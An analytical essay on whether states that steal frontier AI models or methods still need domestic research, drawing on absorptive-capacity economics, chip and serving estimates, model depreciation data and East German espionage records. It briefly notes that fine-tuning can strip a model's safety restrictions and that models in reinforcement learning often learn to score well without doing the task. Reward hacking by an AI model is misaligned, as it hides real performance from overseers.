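*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) sets out a model in which the value of outside knowledge depends on who receives it. The model concerns ordinary companies, which learn of each other's discoveries from products, publications and employees who change jobs. Economists call knowledge a spillover when others get it without paying whoever produced it. Most had assumed that a company could use spillovers at almost no cost, so that spillovers could only discourage research. A company would see little point in paying for a discovery that its rivals would soon be using too.

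In Cohen and Levinthal's account, research produces new knowledge and also teaches a company enough to use knowledge from elsewhere. A company with a lot to learn from its rivals therefore has an extra reason to do research, and in some industries this reason could outweigh the discouragement of knowing that rivals can use its findings too. If the same argument applies to espionage, a state might expand its laboratories because it can steal technology.

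### The 1989 model

Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the central equation. In each period a company's knowledge grows by

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- M is the company's own spending on research, the R of the earlier examples.
- Mⱼ is the research of rival j, and ΣMⱼ is the research of all the rivals together.
- θ is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out. It is 0 if they keep everything to themselves and 1 if everything escapes. (It has nothing to do with Grossman's θ.)
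- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities and government laboratories.
- γ is the share of all this available knowledge that the company manages to use. This is its absorptive capacity, and it also lies between 0 and 1.

A company with a γ of 0 learns only from its own research, however much its rivals leak. γ rises with the company's own research, M, but each extra unit of research raises it by less than the one before.

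γ also depends on a parameter, β, for how much the outside knowledge demands of the learner. If β is 0, anyone can use the knowledge without special expertise, and research makes no difference to γ. A higher β means that a company with a given amount of research absorbs less. Cohen and Levinthal also assume that a higher β makes each extra unit of research more important for learning.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, list what makes knowledge hard to absorb. It may be complex, mostly unwritten, or far removed from the company's needs. It may also build on a long series of earlier findings, or come from a field that moves so fast that a company needs a large staff to keep up. By these criteria, an unpublished method for training AI models should have a much higher β than a finished model with the code to run it.

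In the 1989 model, a company can learn from leaked knowledge without having to search for it. Dreyfus adds the cost of searching, which is the closest this literature comes to the cost of espionage. The company divides a fixed budget between research and search. Dreyfus finds that each makes the other more productive, since the company needs search to find leaked knowledge and research to use it. In the terms used earlier, they are complements in use, but this leaves open what happens to research spending when search becomes cheaper.

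### How larger spillovers can raise research spending

Suppose the company spends one more unit on research. Its knowledge then grows by

1 + γ_M(θΣMⱼ + T)

where γ_M is the amount by which that unit raises γ. The 1 is what the researchers discover themselves. The rest is outside knowledge that the company could not use before and now can. If θ rises, the same improvement in γ applies to a larger pool of knowledge, so a unit of research brings in more than it used to. This is the incentive that Cohen and Levinthal added to the older theory.

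Spillovers also discourage research, as economists already knew, because rivals learn from it too. Each unit of the company's research gives rival j another θγⱼ units of knowledge, so the leak grows with θ, and a stronger rival reduces the company's profit. Larger spillovers also leave the company with more knowledge at any given level of research, and further knowledge is usually worth less to a company that already has plenty.

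An invented example shows how these forces balance. It ignores the rivals' learning for now, so knowledge flows only towards the company. It uses Grünfeld's formula with β in place of 1/a, so γ = M/(M + β). The company values knowledge z at 20√z and pays 1 for each unit of research. With no outside knowledge, it would do 100 units of research. The table shows how much research it does when outside knowledge is available.

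| How demanding the knowledge is (β) | None available | 100 units available | 200 units available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| 100 | 100 | 103 | 109 |
| 400 | 100 | 111 | 121 |

When β is 0, the company closes its laboratory, as a pure thief does in the models of appropriation. When β is 10, it keeps its laboratory at a little over half its old size, mainly to learn. When β is 100 or more, access to outside knowledge makes it do more research than before.

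The case with a β of 100 and 100 units available shows why. If the company kept its research at 100, it would absorb half of what was available and have 150 units of knowledge. One more unit of research would then add 1.25 units of knowledge instead of 1. Each unit of knowledge is worth only about 0.82, because the company already has more of it, but 1.25 times 0.82 is 1.02, slightly more than the unit of research costs.

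The company does more research when knowledge is harder to absorb, but it would still prefer easier knowledge. With 200 units available, it absorbs 169 when the knowledge is easy to absorb (β = 10) and only 46 when it is hard (β = 400), despite doing more than twice as much research in the hard case.

The increase in research also depends on how quickly extra knowledge loses its value. If the company valued its knowledge at 100 times the natural logarithm of z, it would again do 100 units of research on its own, but outside knowledge would make it do less in every row of the table. Outside knowledge is therefore more likely to increase a state's research if each further gain in capability is worth nearly as much as the last, as it might be in a close race. A state that only wants a competent model for its ministries would probably do less research.

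The result can easily reverse once the rivals' learning is included again. In the case above, the company gained only 0.02 from an extra unit of research beyond 100. If each unit also lost it 0.03 by making rivals stronger, it would do less than 100. Cohen and Levinthal expect this effect to be weaker in industries where a rival's progress does a company little harm.

A state can hack a foreign laboratory without exposing its own research, so the spillover rate θ could be high for its rival's research and low for its own. The state may then have a stronger incentive to do research in order to learn than a company in an industry where research leaks both ways. It loses this advantage if it publishes most of its work or if its rival is equally good at spying.

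Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that the increase in research spending Cohen and Levinthal describe is relative to a world without spillovers. The corresponding claim about espionage is that a state does more research if it can steal than if it cannot. The state may still do less research than its victim, or too little to keep up.

Aghion and Jaravel also doubt that the incentive works for every country. If a country has very little absorptive capacity, more outside knowledge may give it no further reason to build any. The table does not show this because its formula assumes that the first units of research add the most to what a country can learn from outside. Grünfeld suggests that an S-shaped curve may be more realistic, though it would make his model much harder to solve. On such a curve, the first few researchers learn almost nothing from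 outside, and the benefits come only once there are enough of them. Easier theft might then encourage research in a country with good laboratories but not in one without any.

Grünfeld writes that Cohen and Levinthal could not solve the full game, in which each company anticipates how the other will respond to its research, so they derived their result from the immediate effects alone and used numerical simulations for the rest. In his own later solution, learning can reduce research.

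### What leaked research is worth

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, examined the need for absorptive capacity in a more general model with many companies. They found that this need makes a company's own research more effective, because the research also helps the company learn. It also lowers what they call the effective spillover, which is the return to one more unit of rivals' research relative to the return to one more unit of the company's own.

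Suppose, in the earlier example, that β is 100, the company does 100 units of research, and the 100 units of available knowledge are a quarter of the 400 that its rivals produced. One more unit of rivals' research then adds 0.125 units to the company's knowledge, because a quarter leaks out and the company absorbs half of that. One more unit of its own research adds 1.25. So although a quarter of the rivals' research leaks, an extra unit of it is worth only a tenth as much to the company as an extra unit of its own. Judging a theft by the volume of files taken would similarly overstate what the thief gained.

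When a company's research is harder to absorb, less of the benefit goes to others. A laboratory whose methods are hard to learn therefore loses less to thieves, even if its security is no better than that of other laboratories.

Leahy and Neary criticise two assumptions in Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 model. The first is that the share of knowledge a company absorbs does not depend on how much there is to learn, so a team of ten would absorb the same share of a hundred stolen documents as of a hundred thousand. The second is that a higher β always makes research more important for learning. If β were so high that nobody could absorb the knowledge, research done to learn from it would be wasted. In the formula behind the table, research increases absorption most when β equals M, and less when the knowledge is easier or harder than that. With a large enough β, research would fall back towards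 100.

### Prior knowledge, judgement and lockout

Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 paper draws mostly on psychology to explain why the ability to use outside knowledge should depend on earlier research. People remember new things by linking them to what they already know, so those who know more about a subject learn more about it. In one experiment, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. People need a good deal of practice on one kind of problem before it helps them with the next.

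An organisation needs more than a few well-informed people to use outside knowledge. Many companies have what Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. But the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation, and when a field is changing quickly, a single gatekeeper may not know who could use a new idea. A state that showed its stolen documents to only two or three trusted scientists, as secrecy might require, would have the same problems.

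Cohen and Levinthal think a company can buy the ability to learn only up to a point, whether by hiring staff, paying consultants or taking over another company. New technical staff take a long time to become useful, because much of what they need to know is unwritten knowledge of the company's own routines and equipment. A state that has neglected research for years is therefore less likely to catch up by recruiting foreign engineers after a theft. The engineers would understand the stolen material, but they would still have to learn how everything else in their new laboratory worked.

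Expertise also helps people judge what is worth having. Anyone who received documents like those Linwei Ding took from Google would have to work out which methods made a large difference and which the company had since dropped. Whoever directs the spies needs similar expertise before the theft to tell them what to look for. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company needs some absorptive capacity to appreciate what absorptive capacity is worth. A government with no AI researchers might underinvest in them for this reason.

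In a fast-moving field, such neglect can become permanent. A company that doesn't invest early misses the signs that the field has become important, so it continues not to invest. If it does notice, catching up takes more investment than it would have earlier, because the company lacks the earlier knowledge that makes new knowledge easier to acquire. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". They mention that a number of companies making electromechanical calculators left the industry when calculators became electronic. They also quote the economist Robert Reich, who feared that the chemical company Monsanto could never return to a type of silicon manufacturing it had given up.

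Lockout would make closing a state's laboratories more damaging than the earlier example suggested, because that example assumed the state could replace lost knowledge at a constant cost. If the cost of rebuilding rises as more knowledge is lost, a state that stops research for five years cannot recover with five years of ordinary spending. But Cohen and Levinthal present lockout as an extreme case and do not estimate how often it happens.

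Cohen and Levinthal's theory also explains why some companies pay for basic research when most of the findings will become public. A company may care less about the findings than about having people who can respond quickly to a competitor's breakthrough, which Cohen and Levinthal call being a "fast second". A state could keep laboratories for the same purpose and judge them by how quickly they use other people's work, without expecting them to reach the frontier.

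### Research that invents and research that copies

Cohen and Levinthal's result depends on the same research both making discoveries and helping a company learn from others. Hammerschmidt (2009), in *Absorptive Capacity*, models these as separate choices. Companies decide how much to spend on inventive research, which makes discoveries, and how much on absorptive research, which helps them learn from a competitor. When spillovers are larger, they spend more on absorptive research. Grünfeld reports that in an early version of the model they also spend less on inventive research, and that total research spending can rise.

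Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, finds that spillovers can reduce total research. In the model, two companies choose their research and then compete in the market. Their "idiosyncratic" research produces original results, some of which leak to the rival. Their "identical" research repeats what the rival is doing, and a company that does none of it learns nothing from outside. As spillovers grow, the companies cut original research by more than they increase identical research. This result depends on several conditions, including strongly diminishing returns to research. Bae draws lessons for newly industrialised countries, and sees a case for subsidising original research and taxing the imitative kind.

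One reason companies in Bae's model cut original research is that the results leak to the rival, which hardly applies to a thief. But original research can fall even without this leakage. In the invented example, with a β of 100 and 200 units of knowledge available, none of it flowing back, the company did 109 units of research when the same work both produced inventions and built its ability to absorb knowledge. If only separate absorptive research raises γ, by the same formula, the company does best with about 41 units of absorptive research and 41 of original research. Its total is then 83 units, compared with 100 without spillovers, and it does less than half as much original research.

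The reason is that knowledge absorbed from outside can now replace original research. The company wants 100 units of knowledge, because beyond that point a discovery is worth less than it costs to make. It absorbs 59 from outside, so it needs only 41 discoveries of its own. Unlike in the earlier version, the company can cut its original research without losing the ability to learn.

Much therefore depends on whether a state can train people to use stolen technology without having them do original work. Cohen and Levinthal would expect this to be difficult, because they consider learning and solving new problems so similar that they see little reason to distinguish how people acquire the two abilities. Their view is persuasive for someone who has to find out why a training run failed, but less so for someone who repeats an experiment with detailed instructions. The imitative research Bae describes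 is still research, so a government that paid for it could report a large AI budget and thousands of active scientists while original work declined.

### Evidence from companies and industries

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on American manufacturers, using Federal Trade Commission data for 1975 to 1977 on 1,719 business units of 318 firms in 151 lines of business. They combined these data with a survey in which managers of research laboratories rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their industry.

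The survey did not measure how hard the knowledge was to learn, so Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a company to use than applied sciences such as metallurgy, because basic scientists do not have the company's problems in mind. If companies do research partly to learn, their research spending should rise more with the relevance of a basic science than with that of an applied one.

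Among the 1,302 business units with research spending, that spending was higher by an estimated 0.189 per cent of sales for each additional point of relevance of a basic science, and lower by 0.080 per cent of sales for each additional point of relevance of an applied science. Cohen and Levinthal had classed computer science as applied, but its result was more like that of a basic science. They suggested that its rapid progress made it harder to keep up with. This explanation is plausible and would suggest a high β for AI research, but they offered it after seeing the result.

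They measured spillovers by asking how well companies could protect their innovations through patents, secrecy, a head start and other means. Strong protection did more to encourage research in industries that relied on applied science than in those that relied on basic science, which fits the theory. Among four broad industries examined separately, research spending rose with spillovers in two, chemicals and electrical equipment. These results fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods.

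This is the most relevant evidence that access to other people's knowledge can increase research spending, but it is rather thin. Cohen and Levinthal say that the figures for the two industries are not a direct test of their model. Industries close to basic science may also spend more on research simply because they have more promising things to investigate.

Later studies focus less on spending. Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, studied productivity growth in a panel of industries across twelve OECD countries. They found that research had a substantial effect on both innovation and catching up with the technological leaders. Workforce skills and education also played a major role, while trade had only a small effect. The finding on skills gives some support to the idea that a state with good engineers could partly catch up while doing little research.

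In *Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*, Cassiman and Veugelers used survey data on Belgian manufacturing firms and found evidence that innovation activities, including a firm's own research, cooperation with others and the purchase of technology, complement each other. Their later article, *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (2006), combined two tests for this. An "adoption" test checks whether firms that do one activity also tend to do the other. A "productivity" test checks whether firms that do both perform better than the separate effects of each would predict.

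The productivity test checks for complements in use. The adoption test comes closer to checking for complements in spending, but it can mislead, because ambitious managers might expand the laboratory and buy technology at the same time without one causing the other. To learn how cheap theft affects research, one would want to see how firms changed their own research when outside technology suddenly became cheaper.

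### Objections to the evidence

Researchers often measure absorptive capacity by research spending, which makes the theory hard to test because the same figure has to represent both what a company invents and how well it learns. This measure also leaves open the objection from *R&D/Returns Causality* that companies with large research budgets may be more capable to begin with.

A defender of the theory can also explain away most results that contradict it. If a company spends heavily on research and learns nothing, perhaps it did the wrong kind. If a company learns quickly without spending anything on research, perhaps its staff gained their knowledge elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal say that manufacturing experience and technical training build absorptive capacity too. The claim that a thief needs domestic research would mean little if its defenders could count as research whatever experience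 turned out to be enough.

A better test would measure what a company's people can do without using its research budget. Leahy and Neary call a study by Katharine Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive. She used one dataset to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure the spillovers around them. The innovators' exports responded more to spillovers and less to costs. This avoids using research budgets to measure both the firms' abilities and the spillovers, but better-run firms may still be more likely both to innovate and to learn.

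A company that sells a technology often supplies documentation, trains the buyer's staff and helps fix problems, because it wants to be paid and to sell the next version. A thief has to get the technology working without the developer's help. Buyers with weak laboratories therefore probably do better than thieves with equally weak ones, and studies of purchased technology may understate how much expertise a thief needs.

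But a thief may also get material that no seller would share, such as records of failed experiments or internal messages between engineers explaining a fault. These could replace some of the missing help, at least for readers who know enough to understand them.

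## What a thief needs to run, adapt and surpass a stolen model

How much a state needs to know about AI to profit from a theft depends partly on what it wants to do with the stolen files. It might run the technology unchanged, or adapt it to a new task, another language or different chips. It might also try to overtake the developer by building something better. The table shows roughly what each use requires.

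| Stolen asset | Run it as it is | Adapt it | Build a better successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips to hold and run the model; engineers who can operate large clusters | Examples of the new task or language; a few people who have trained models before | Compute on the developer's scale; new data; researchers to work out a recipe that the weights do not reveal |
| Serving code | Weights to go with it; machines like the victim's | Engineers who know the thief's own chips well | Of little use alone |
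| Training code | Compute for a whole training run, and the data | Engineers and researchers who can tell which settings matter | The same, plus new ideas |
| Algorithmic secrets | A laboratory that already trains models | Small experiments to fit the method to the thief's models | Researchers who can add discoveries of their own |

Only the case at the top left of the table needs almost no AI researchers. But a thief who takes the weights may also get some of the other assets. Banerjee expects anyone able to steal a model's weights to have taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets as well.

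### Loading the weights

People who argue that stolen weights make research unnecessary usually say that the weights work as soon as someone loads them. RAND says a thief also needs the architecture and the compute to run the model. The architecture is easier to get than the compute, because an engineer could memorize it and many employees need to know it. Nobody has to understand why each weight has the value it does. The chips multiply and add numbers in an order that the architecture fixes, and they would produce the same answers in any country.

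Skeptics of this argument reply that running a frontier model for many users at once is a hard engineering problem. Knowing how much hardware this takes helps in judging their objection.

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so this estimate is based on a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights of one byte each, which makes a file of 5 terabytes. The hypothetical chips have 192 gigabytes of fast memory, which they can read at 8 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centres, comes close to these figures.

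- **Weights.** Holding 5,000 gigabytes takes at least 27 chips.
- **Conversations.** The chips also have to store intermediate results for every conversation. At 100 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes. A rack of 72 chips has about 13,800 gigabytes of memory, so it has room for the weights and about 880 such conversations.
- **Speed.** With hundreds of conversations under way, a chip has to read nearly everything in its memory to add one token to each of them. This takes 24 milliseconds, so a conversation could grow by about 42 tokens a second at best. Chips also spend time waiting for one another, which makes 20 a safer guess.
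- **Output.** At that speed the rack writes about 17,600 tokens a second, or 1.5 billion a day.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $50,000 each, the 72 chips in the rack would cost $3.6 million. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor. A government that wanted to run 100,000 agents at once would need 114 racks with about 8,200 chips, costing some $410 million. That is roughly a quarter of what analysts think DeepSeek has spent on servers. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, together they need about 15 megawatts, which is small for a modern data centre.

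The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate covers only the text the model writes, and agents usually read far more than they write. A model with 1 trillion weights would fit on a single server with eight of these chips. On older chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, the larger model would need 63 chips before it could handle one conversation. Engineers can also shrink a model by rounding each weight to half a byte, which usually lowers its quality.

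Even so, most governments that can buy any advanced chips would have enough hardware to use a stolen model themselves. Selling it worldwide would be harder. Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

### Why the engineering is hard

On the same rack, a single conversation might run at about 100 tokens a second. An engineer who gets the stolen model to answer one question at a time has therefore shown that it works, but is getting only about 0.5 per cent of the rack's potential output. Getting the rest requires software that spreads the model over the chips, groups hundreds of requests into each step, fits their intermediate results into memory and keeps running when a chip fails.

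Much of the software for running models is free. vLLM, for example, is an open-source program that serves published models on common chips, and an engineer can learn to use it without being able to write it. A stolen model with an unusual design, or chips that vLLM does not support, would require new code. Stolen serving code could help with the unusual design, but it might rely on storage and monitoring systems that exist only in the victim's data centres.

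Running a stolen model is hard, as the doubters say, but the work is engineering rather than AI research. Chinese internet companies already serve large models to the public, so China has plenty of engineers who can do it. A state without such companies could try to hire a few dozen of these engineers, or accept that its expensive chips will run at a tenth of their capacity. Running a stolen model unchanged therefore requires almost no research, unless only a domestic AI industry could have trained the engineers.

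### Changing the model

Some adaptations are easy. Banerjee notes that a thief could remove a model's safety restrictions by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples). Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips store several other numbers alongside each one. The model above would need 80 terabytes, or more than 400 chips. Engineers often avoid this memory requirement by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model.

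Moving the model to different chips is harder, but engineers can tell when they have succeeded. The model should give almost the same outputs on the new chips as on the old ones. If it doesn't, they can compare the two calculations step by step to find where the numbers diverge.

A new task offers no such check. Suppose a navy wants the stolen model to plan supplies for its ships, in its own language and by its own rules. Someone has to collect examples, decide what counts as a good plan, and test whether the extra training has damaged the model's other abilities. The navy has data that the original developer lacks. But the people who turn that data into training examples and tests need to have done similar work before, or they may spend months improving the wrong thing.

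Reinforcement learning takes more expertise. The model attempts a task thousands of times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models often learn to score well without accomplishing the task, and an inexperienced team could easily mistake this for progress. A state that wants a stolen model to do something really new therefore needs a research group, though a much smaller one than a frontier laboratory has.

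Algorithmic secrets almost always need adapting. A training method, for example, comes with settings that its inventors chose for their own models, data and chips. A laboratory with a smaller model would have to repeat some of their experiments to find settings that suit its own model. This is much cheaper than discovering the method, but only a laboratory that trains models can do it.

### Building a better model

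A state that steals a model's weights can train the model further without repeating the compute that went into the original run. It would not know what mixture of data the developer used or how the developer adjusted the settings during training, so its first attempts could well make the model worse. To get clearly ahead, it would eventually have to train a new model, which would require the developer's methods or equally good ones.

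A thief also needs compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of better training methods and cheaper chips. More actors can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each actor can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). If all actors share the improvements equally, those who spend most on compute stay ahead, even as older capabilities spread to others. Their lead shrinks only where performance approaches a ceiling, as it did long ago in reading handwritten digits.

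A thief with perfect access to the victim's methods is in much the same position as those other actors. A state that steals every method on the day of its discovery, but always has a tenth of the victim's compute, would stay about ten months behind if performance depends only on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and if this product grows about fifteenfold a year at the frontier, a rate based on figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. With a third of the compute, it would stay about five months behind. To take the lead under these assumptions, it would need more compute than the victim or discoveries of its own.

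Pilz and colleagues add that training on this scale is a complex engineering problem that requires talented researchers, so a state cannot get a powerful model with money alone. They wrote in 2023, before AI agents did much of the work, but the point about compute does not depend on who writes the code.

Developers evidently think their methods would help competitors. The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. Those competitors have laboratories where they could use the material, but a ministry without one might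 gain very little from it.

### How a stolen model ages

Stolen weights stay the same after the theft, while other people's models get better. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch from one AI model to another by changing a line of text. They followed the weekly sales of each model version from February 2024 to October 2026.

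The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4 per cent of its original share. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost, and price cuts had almost no effect. In Zhang and colleagues' fitted model, a version's share decays at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth in rivals' capability, so existing versions lose share faster when the frontier advances faster.

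These figures are shares of a rapidly growing market, so a state would not lose 96 per cent of the benefit of a stolen model in a year. Revenue on the marketplace rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 per cent less than at the start. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch, so the figures measure how soon people find something better when they can choose.

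How long a stolen model stays useful depends on what it is used for. The half-life of a frontier version's share was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, while in translation the share did not decline. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model to translate intercepted letters could probably keep using it for years. If it uses the model to look for flaws in foreign software, the model will become less useful as soon as the defenders have searched the same software with a better one.

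A stolen model also gives an advantage only while it is better than the models anyone can download. Banerjee supposes, without measuring it, that open-weight models might be only a couple of months behind the frontier. The average lag of seven months for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, is a rough upper figure. On these numbers, stealing a model on the day of its release gives a state an advantage of between two and seven months over a state that steals nothing. After that, a free model would be better than the stolen one. Stealing a model before its release extends the advantage by however long the developer would have kept it back.

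The frontier has also been moving faster. The best score on an index that combines many AI tests grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. More recently, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code. Their prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Prediction error on one company's code does not translate directly into usefulness, but if the acceleration is general, a stolen model will be out of date sooner than the marketplace data suggest.

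Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses value at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year. Half to three fifths of it therefore remains after one year, compared with 4 per cent for a single version. This capability lies in things such as methods and experience, which are much closer to algorithmic secrets than to weights. Stolen secrets may therefore keep their value several times as long as stolen weights, but only if the thief has a next model to use them in.

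### A stolen model as a research assistant

A frontier model can now do some of the work of AI research, so a state that steals one might also gain some of the absorptive capacity that this account has so far attributed only to people.

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that the company's agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code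 that runs and serves models. This is a problem for a thief of weights, who needs serving code first.

The median researcher's use of the agents costs $2,400 a day at list prices (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026), and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the working time they would take people, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

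METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-specified tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but considered this judgement very uncertain (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

### How much research it could replace

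The agents can provide some of the help that a thief lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as people took their problems to agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A state that cannot get stolen training code to work could also ask the developer's model for help, if it has stolen that too. The model can read the code, compare it with the error messages and suggest a cause.

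The model could also go through the stolen documents, and might sort the important methods from the abandoned ones reasonably well. Banerjee adds that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the weights may contain some of the developer's algorithmic secrets, which the thief could extract by asking the model. A reader of the post doubted that this would work with current models.

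The agents may contribute more than routine work. When the researchers OpenAI interviewed discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, they credited those ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about training. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to frontier agents.

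That answer also implies that the respondent wanted to keep the other 60 per cent. All these figures come from laboratories full of experts, who choose what to delegate and notice when the result is wrong. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may reflect better choices by its researchers. A newcomer would delegate the wrong tasks more often. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. In November, researchers were still complaining about the agents' judgement.

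Checking matters because errors accumulate. If a project has five consecutive tasks, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, and the failures are independent and nobody notices them, the whole project succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. An expert who catches and repairs each failure still saves almost half the work. The same agents are therefore very useful to a laboratory with such experts and nearly useless to one without them. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

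Compute limits the benefit as well. If 1,000 researchers each used the median $2,400 a day for 250 working days, the bill at list prices would be $600 million a year. A thief would pay only for chips, electricity and engineers, but it would also have to run the experiments that the agents propose. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a forum comment on OpenAI's November figures, Grendel1209 (2026) observes that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off while agent use soared. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, and disputes a statement by Anthropic that implies they would have to work about forty times as fast. On either view, a state with many agents and few chips would gain much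 less than the agents' output suggests.

A stolen AI assistant also goes out of date. A state that stole OpenAI's best model in March and never replaced it would have stayed at a success rate of roughly 23 per cent while OpenAI's rose to 46 per cent.

Whether AI can replace a thief's researchers depends on whether it adds to their knowledge or multiplies it. In the earlier example, a state that closed its laboratories could use stolen technology for three years, until its stock of experience had shrunk from 100 units to less than the required 50. A stolen model that adds 20 units of its own extends this to five years, while one that multiplies the state's experience by 1.5 extends it to four. The difference is much greater for a state that starts with no experience, which could use stolen technology without any researchers if the model added 50 units but would gain nothing from a multiplier.

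The figures from 2026 suggest that AI multiplies experts' work more than it replaces it, because experts direct the agents and check their output. This could change quickly. OpenAI aims to have a human-supervised automated AI researcher by March 2028. One of the researchers it interviewed had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If a state stole a model that could choose its own experiments and judge the results, it would need very few researchers. It would still have to run those experiments on its own chips, while competing with a developer that had the same model and probably many more chips.

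## What espionage did for East German productivity and research

No public record shows how stealing a frontier AI model affects a country's laboratories, but East Germany left detailed records of an earlier campaign of theft. Its secret police, the Stasi, stole technology from Western companies for decades and kept a database of what it received. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used the database to estimate how the theft affected East Germany's industrial productivity and its own research. The revised version in the *American Economic Review* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) has somewhat different figures.

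### What the Stasi received

East Germany had trouble buying advanced technology because the West restricted exports to communist countries. It relied increasingly on the Stasi's department for science and technology, which had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. Most of the department's informants were engineers or other salaried employees of Western companies, often in the middle ranks. The database lists 2,968 informants, who delivered 189,725 items of information between 1968 and 1989. Half of them delivered four items or fewer each. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344.

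Specialists at the Stasi described each item of intelligence with keywords and passed it on to state companies and research institutes. Companies could also order what they needed. In 1986 the optical instrument maker Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered several items for the project in 1988. The Stasi also opened a branch office inside the company. East Germany needed engineers who knew the field to give its spies such precise instructions.

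Glitz and Meyersson assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to industries, which let them match 151,627 items to at least one of 16 industries. An item could count towards several industries. Electronics, which includes computers and office machines, received 100,279 items, followed by chemicals with 33,409.

### The effect on productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. Glitz and Meyersson calculated it for each industry in both countries. Their measure of the gap, g, is the natural logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP. When g is 0, the two are equal. When g is 1, West Germany gets about 2.7 times as much output from the same labour and capital. In simplified notation, their main equation is

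change in g over the next three years = ρ(S/Y) + ηP + κg + industry effect + year effect + error

- S is the number of stolen items that concerned the industry over the previous three years, and Y is the industry's East German output in millions of euros.
- P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications per million euros of output, which stands in for their research.
- g on the right-hand side is the gap at the start, because industries that are far behind may catch up faster.
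- ρ is the effect of espionage, and it is negative if espionage narrows the gap.

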